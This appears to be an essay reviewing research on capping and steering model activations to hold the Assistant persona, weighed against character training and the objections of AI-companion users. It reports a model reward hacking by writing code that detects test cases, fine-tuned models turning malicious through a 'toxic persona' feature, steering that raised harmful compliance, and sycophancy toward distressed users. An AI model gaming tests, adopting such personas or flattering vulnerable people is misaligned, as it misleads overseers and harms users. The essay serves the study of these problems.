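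Some evidence on reasoning models comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, October 2026), which applied capping to Qwen3.5-27B while it reasoned through programming tasks. The goal was to reduce reward hacking, not to hold a persona. In reward hacking, a model cheats to get a good score, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. On tasks with faulty tests that only a cheat could pass, the model cheated 27% of the time. Capping its activations along a "hacking" direction lowered that to 3% or less, with no significant loss in performance on the normal versions of the tasks.

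The result shows that capping can work on a newer model as it reasons, but it gives less reason to think capping is the best tool. A written list of principles in the prompt lowered cheating to 2%, although the researchers expect such prompts to weaken over long contexts. With constant steering using a specially optimised vector, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the normal tasks, up from 75%. The successful cap set an upper limit on a bad direction, whereas the Assistant Axis method sets a floor. When Meek and colleagues set a floor along a direction associated with the written principles, it tended to work less well.

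### Directions that shift, and side effects

A more basic worry is that a direction may change meaning when the model changes persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) compares trait vectors extracted from a model as the default Assistant with vectors extracted while it played other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed between personas, and these differences went along with differences in how well the vectors worked for steering and monitoring. A vector taken from the Assistant may therefore be least reliable once the model has left that persona, which is when a clamp is needed.

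*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model was playing an evil persona, steering it along one direction in its activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. With the same steering, the default Assistant complied 45% of the time. On a separate rating of how evil the text sounded, steering raised the evil persona's score from 3.14 to 4.9 and left the Assistant's at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to strengthen whichever character is already active.

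The objection is stronger against persona vectors than against the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues built the axis from hundreds of characters as well as the Assistant, so it describes more than the region around the Assistant, and capping reduced harm in models that jailbreaks had already pushed into another role. But they set the floor and the direction once, using responses to short prompts. It is an open question whether both still fit a model two hundred messages into a relationship with a user.

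Steering a model towards one behaviour can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards about fifty behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction.

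The side effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it more open about its uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues also found that a steering direction's similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests did not predict its effect on refusals, although the usual safety check is to confirm that the two directions are dissimilar.

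Ong and colleagues tested constant steering, so their figures are not estimates for capping. But if a cap acts on a large share of ordinary tokens, it is closer to constant steering than its description suggests, and four benchmarks would miss most of the side effects. A model could become slightly more verbose, or less frank about what it doesn't know, without scoring lower on GSM8k. Using only the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A lab could partly address the problem by using such forecasts to decide what to test before it turned on a cap.

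These objections take away some of the advantage of not having to retrain, but they don't show that capping fails. A developer would have to repeat the calibration for each model and test the capped version about as thoroughly as a new release.

### Whether any lab uses it

No lab appears to have said publicly that it caps a model's persona in a product. Lu and colleagues call production use an open challenge. The public can try capping in a research demonstration, Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), which shows an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B beside a capped one and offers sample conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud.

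According to Meek and colleagues, production systems already use a related technique, in which simple classifiers read a model's activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. These classifiers monitor the activations but do not change them.

Anthropic has also described altering a product's activations for a purpose unrelated to persona. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) quotes the company's technical documentation for Claude Fable 5, which listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic could use to limit the model's help with AI development. According to the documentation, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic eventually reversed the policy. A lab that clamped its model's persona would have to decide whether to tell its users, and this episode is a good reason to tell them.

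## The case against clamping: train a better character, or allow more than one

A cap can only bring a model back to the character it already has. If that character flatters people, the capped model will keep flattering them. The AI HEART Project, which works on safer interaction between people and chatbots, makes this point in a critique also titled *The Assistant Axis*, arguing that a model can stay perfectly in role and still harm someone, for example by dwelling on their worries with them for hours. Sycophancy was routine in the chat logs of harmed users, which supports this argument.

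The critique is less convincing in its claim that capping would interfere with refusals because refusing an unsafe request means moving away from the Assistant. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. Exaggerated helpfulness, another concern in the critique, is more of a risk with constant steering than with a cap, which moves the model only as far as the floor.

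Some critics conclude that labs should put their effort into training a better character. Others doubt that there should be only one. *The Assistant Axis*, which introduced capping, partly agrees with the critics. It concludes that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant, and calls for better training as well as steering.

### How training damages a character and repairs it

Some of the best evidence that training can change a whole character comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each copy then misbehaved on unrelated topics. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first.

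To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called features. The comparison had three steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 questions and record each feature's average activity.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose.
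3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 to see which ones cause misbehaviour.

This left ten features. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the damaged copies reduced their misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it removed almost all the misbehaviour in the copy trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

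The repair took surprisingly little data. Wang and colleagues took the copy that 6,000 examples of insecure code had damaged and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, almost no misaligned answers remained. Training the damaged copy instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.5%. But on a broader test some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level, and the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

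This weakens one argument for clamping, that retraining is slow. But Wang and colleagues knew what was wrong with their model, which misbehaved from the first message, and they claim only that this kind of damage is easy to repair. A model that drifts twelve turns into a sad conversation may behave well at first, and nobody knows which 120 examples would prevent the drift.

They also found a way to use activations without altering a deployed model. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who noticed this could clean the data.

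In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active in the damaged models. Many of them related to answering questions or giving advice. The one whose activity fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring this feature alone brought misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1%. GPT-5 described replies with the feature turned down as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and those with it turned up as clear, practical advice. The feature sounds a lot like the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues found by a different method in different models.

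Turning down the helpful features in a healthy GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious. This fits the angel and demon comparison, where leaving the Assistant also does not by itself make a model harmful. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since taken the same approach, studying suppressed features, such as those for refusals and empathetic language, as well as strengthened ones.

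OpenAI's follow-up arguably supports clamping as much as training, because adding one direction undid the damage without retraining. Whether that would work elsewhere depends on what bad training does. *persona corruption and role miscasting* describes two possibilities. Narrow training might make every role worse, including the Assistant, or it might leave the Assistant unharmed but make the model slip into a bad role more easily. Clamping a model to a corrupted Assistant would achieve little. OpenAI's result suggests that GPT-4o still had a decent Assistant to return to.

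### Training a character on purpose

AI companies say little about how they train character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the process in *Open Character Training*. They used a three-step method to train 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, into each of three small models.

They first write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

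Next comes preference training. A larger teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the student model answers the same prompts without seeing it. The student then learns to prefer the teacher's replies to its own, by reducing this quantity (leaving out two smaller terms that keep training stable):

loss = −log σ(β · (Δ_teacher − Δ_student))

Each Δ is how much training has raised the student's log-probability for that reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both Δs are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the teacher's reply has gained 10 and the student's own reply has lost 10, the loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13.

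In the last step, the student generates 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train it on these texts, which add details that the constitution left out. For example, a Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To test how deeply the models had taken on the new character, Maiya and colleagues told them to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, then checked whether a classifier could still identify the persona from the reply. Models that had the persona only from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and character training preserved it best on average.

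In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the second, after the prompt "tell me more". The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 score on that second reply (1 is perfect). The other rows show how often a judge model found the character-trained reply more coherent than the reply it was compared with.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
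|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, with self-reflection added | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

These are good results for training, but they don't show that it beats capping, because they compare it with ordinary constant steering, which sometimes made models rant or become incoherent. Ordinary steering may also be an outdated baseline. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering only selected attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information between tokens) controls a persona with much less loss of coherence.

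The task was also different. Maiya and colleagues wanted to give a model an unusual persona, while a cap is supposed to keep the usual one. Their tests lasted one or two turns, so none followed a distressed user through a long conversation. The classifier measured whether a reply sounded loving or sarcastic, not whether it was safe.

Training also has side effects. Maiya and colleagues report little or no change in ability except with the harmful persona, and most of their scores support this. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are well beyond the margin of error, although the other two models showed no comparable drop.

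A larger worry is that training a model to be kinder to people in distress could make the worst conversations worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that models trained to be warmer were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false beliefs, and that their accuracy fell especially when users expressed emotion or vulnerability.

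### Judgment instead of narrow rules

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026, is the most ambitious public attempt to define an assistant's character. Willison (2026) puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* notes that Anthropic confirmed training its models on an earlier version. If the Assistant's problem is the void that nostalgebraist described, the constitution is a direct attempt to fill it. Anthropic calls it a step towards better role models for AI than HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

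*Coherence, Not Conformity* (2026), by Anne Solance and her AI companion, Chadrien Solance, quotes the passages in Anthropic's constitution that explain why the company prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. The reason given is that narrow training can have broad effects. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. Emergent misalignment spreads in the same way, except that the character that spreads is malicious instead of defensive.

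That reasoning counts against narrow training more than against capping. A cap doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model anything about what kind of entity it is. But it resembles a strict rule in that it applies even when departing from the Assistant would help the person. The constitution also says that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals, which is a reason to want a backstop.

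There is little evidence on whether a long constitution reduces drift. Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, Claude Opus 5's behaviour drifted far more than Claude Fable 5.1's, although Anthropic presumably trained both on some version of its constitution. Their scale would also give a model a bad score for showing tastes of its own, even if it had been trained to have them.

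### The objection from people with AI companions

The Solances warn that clamping would flatten characters that people have built on purpose. One such character, Chadrien, depends on memory systems, written identity documents and agreed ways of correcting mistakes. The Solances say they build depth through the same messages that lower a model's projection, such as emotional disclosure and questions about its own nature. They think capping treats the relationship itself as a fault. They also object that the Assistant is only an average of what a model has learned, and that nobody has shown it is an ideal.

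They accept that the harmful conversations in *The Assistant Axis* are disturbing, and they don't oppose all intervention. But they dislike using the same cap for someone spiralling into delusion and someone who has spent months building a stable character. They propose a tight cap for new users and a looser one for established users who show no signs of harm, tightened again if a user starts to sound isolated.

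This proposal is risky because a long relationship isn't good evidence of safety. Given the *DelusionEval* results, a schedule that relaxed over time could relax just as the model's safeguards were weakening. A person who is becoming delusional may also look like a satisfied long-term user for months.

The Solances offer a test as evidence that a companion can be safe. Anne asked Chadrien what it would say if she could move her consciousness into its world and leave her body behind as a husk. It refused at once and told her to stay with the people who needed her. So a companion character can get such a question right, but this was one reply to a question that Anne soon admitted was a test. We can't infer from it how the character would respond to a user after weeks of real despair.

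*the lighthouse effect article 11* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI character, is much more hostile. The character says of Anthropic, "They're building mechanisms to prevent us from becoming anything else." The post states the fear clearly, but it is poor evidence of what any model wants, because a model asked to write as a suppressed AI can draw on plenty of fiction.

Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work on the Assistant Axis, responded to some of these worries on X, in replies the Solances quote. Lindsey wrote that Llama was showing "just shallow sycophancy" when it encouraged a suicidal user, and that this didn't mean a language model couldn't genuinely care. Lindsey also thought Claude seemed to have a richer default persona than the models in the experiments, and said it isn't good for people, "or, I imagine, for the model", if the model becomes a fundamentally different person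 in every conversation.

The remark about sycophancy is a fair reading of the transcript, but it doesn't answer the complaint about uniformity. A cap responds to the projection, and nobody has shown that the projection can distinguish shallow flattery from a steady, caring character. The point about becoming a different person is a good argument for stability, but not for the Assistant in particular, because a companion that stays the same for a year is stable too. The Solances accept the point for that reason.

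Lindsey's aside about the model raises the question of its welfare, if it has any. Stability might be good for a model, but forcing its activations into a healthy-looking range might improve the measurements without improving its welfare. *Opus 4.7 Part 3* warns that a lab relying on a model's self-reports and internal signs of emotion could end up optimising those signs, much as people learn to tell everyone they are fine. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* adds that an intervention can improve many indicators at once and still damage something healthy. Its example is a model whose internal state has been shifted to look as if it were succeeding at a task when it is failing. A cap could do something similar to a model talking to a person in crisis, if part of what it removes is an appropriate response to bad news, though no one has tested this.

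### Personas people choose and personas models fall into

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating role-play, where somebody decides that the model should play a character, with drift, where the model's persona changes during a conversation without anyone deciding that it should.

Anthropic's constitution already allows Claude to play chosen characters. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can give it a different name and personality. They can also turn on "relationship personas", for example in a companionship app, as long as Claude stays honest. Saying false things in a role doesn't count as lying if both sides know it is a role.

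A single fixed floor fits badly with this policy because it applies regardless of how the model moved away from the Assistant. A companion that an operator designed and a search assistant that has declared its love for a journalist could have the same projection. The conflict may be mild, since the capped Qwen could still play an information broker. If it isn't, a lab could measure the normal range of each approved persona and set a separate floor for each, which would keep a model playing a ship's captain in that role. Every persona would need its own calibration, and Lu and colleagues tried this only for the default Assistant.

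A persona isn't safe just because a user chose it, though. Someone who uses a jailbreak to make a model play an eco-extremist has chosen that persona too. A lab that allowed more personas would still need to limit what any of them may do.

The line is also harder to draw when a companion develops gradually. Anne Solance set out to build Chadrien, but many people probably acquire a companion one message at a time, without having chosen the result. The constitution has a useful standard for a related problem, which is that reliance on Claude is acceptable if "a person would endorse [it] on reflection". A companion that keeps its character and tells its user to see friends could meet that standard. Qwen's promise to stay with an isolated user forever probably wouldn't, even if the user had asked for it.
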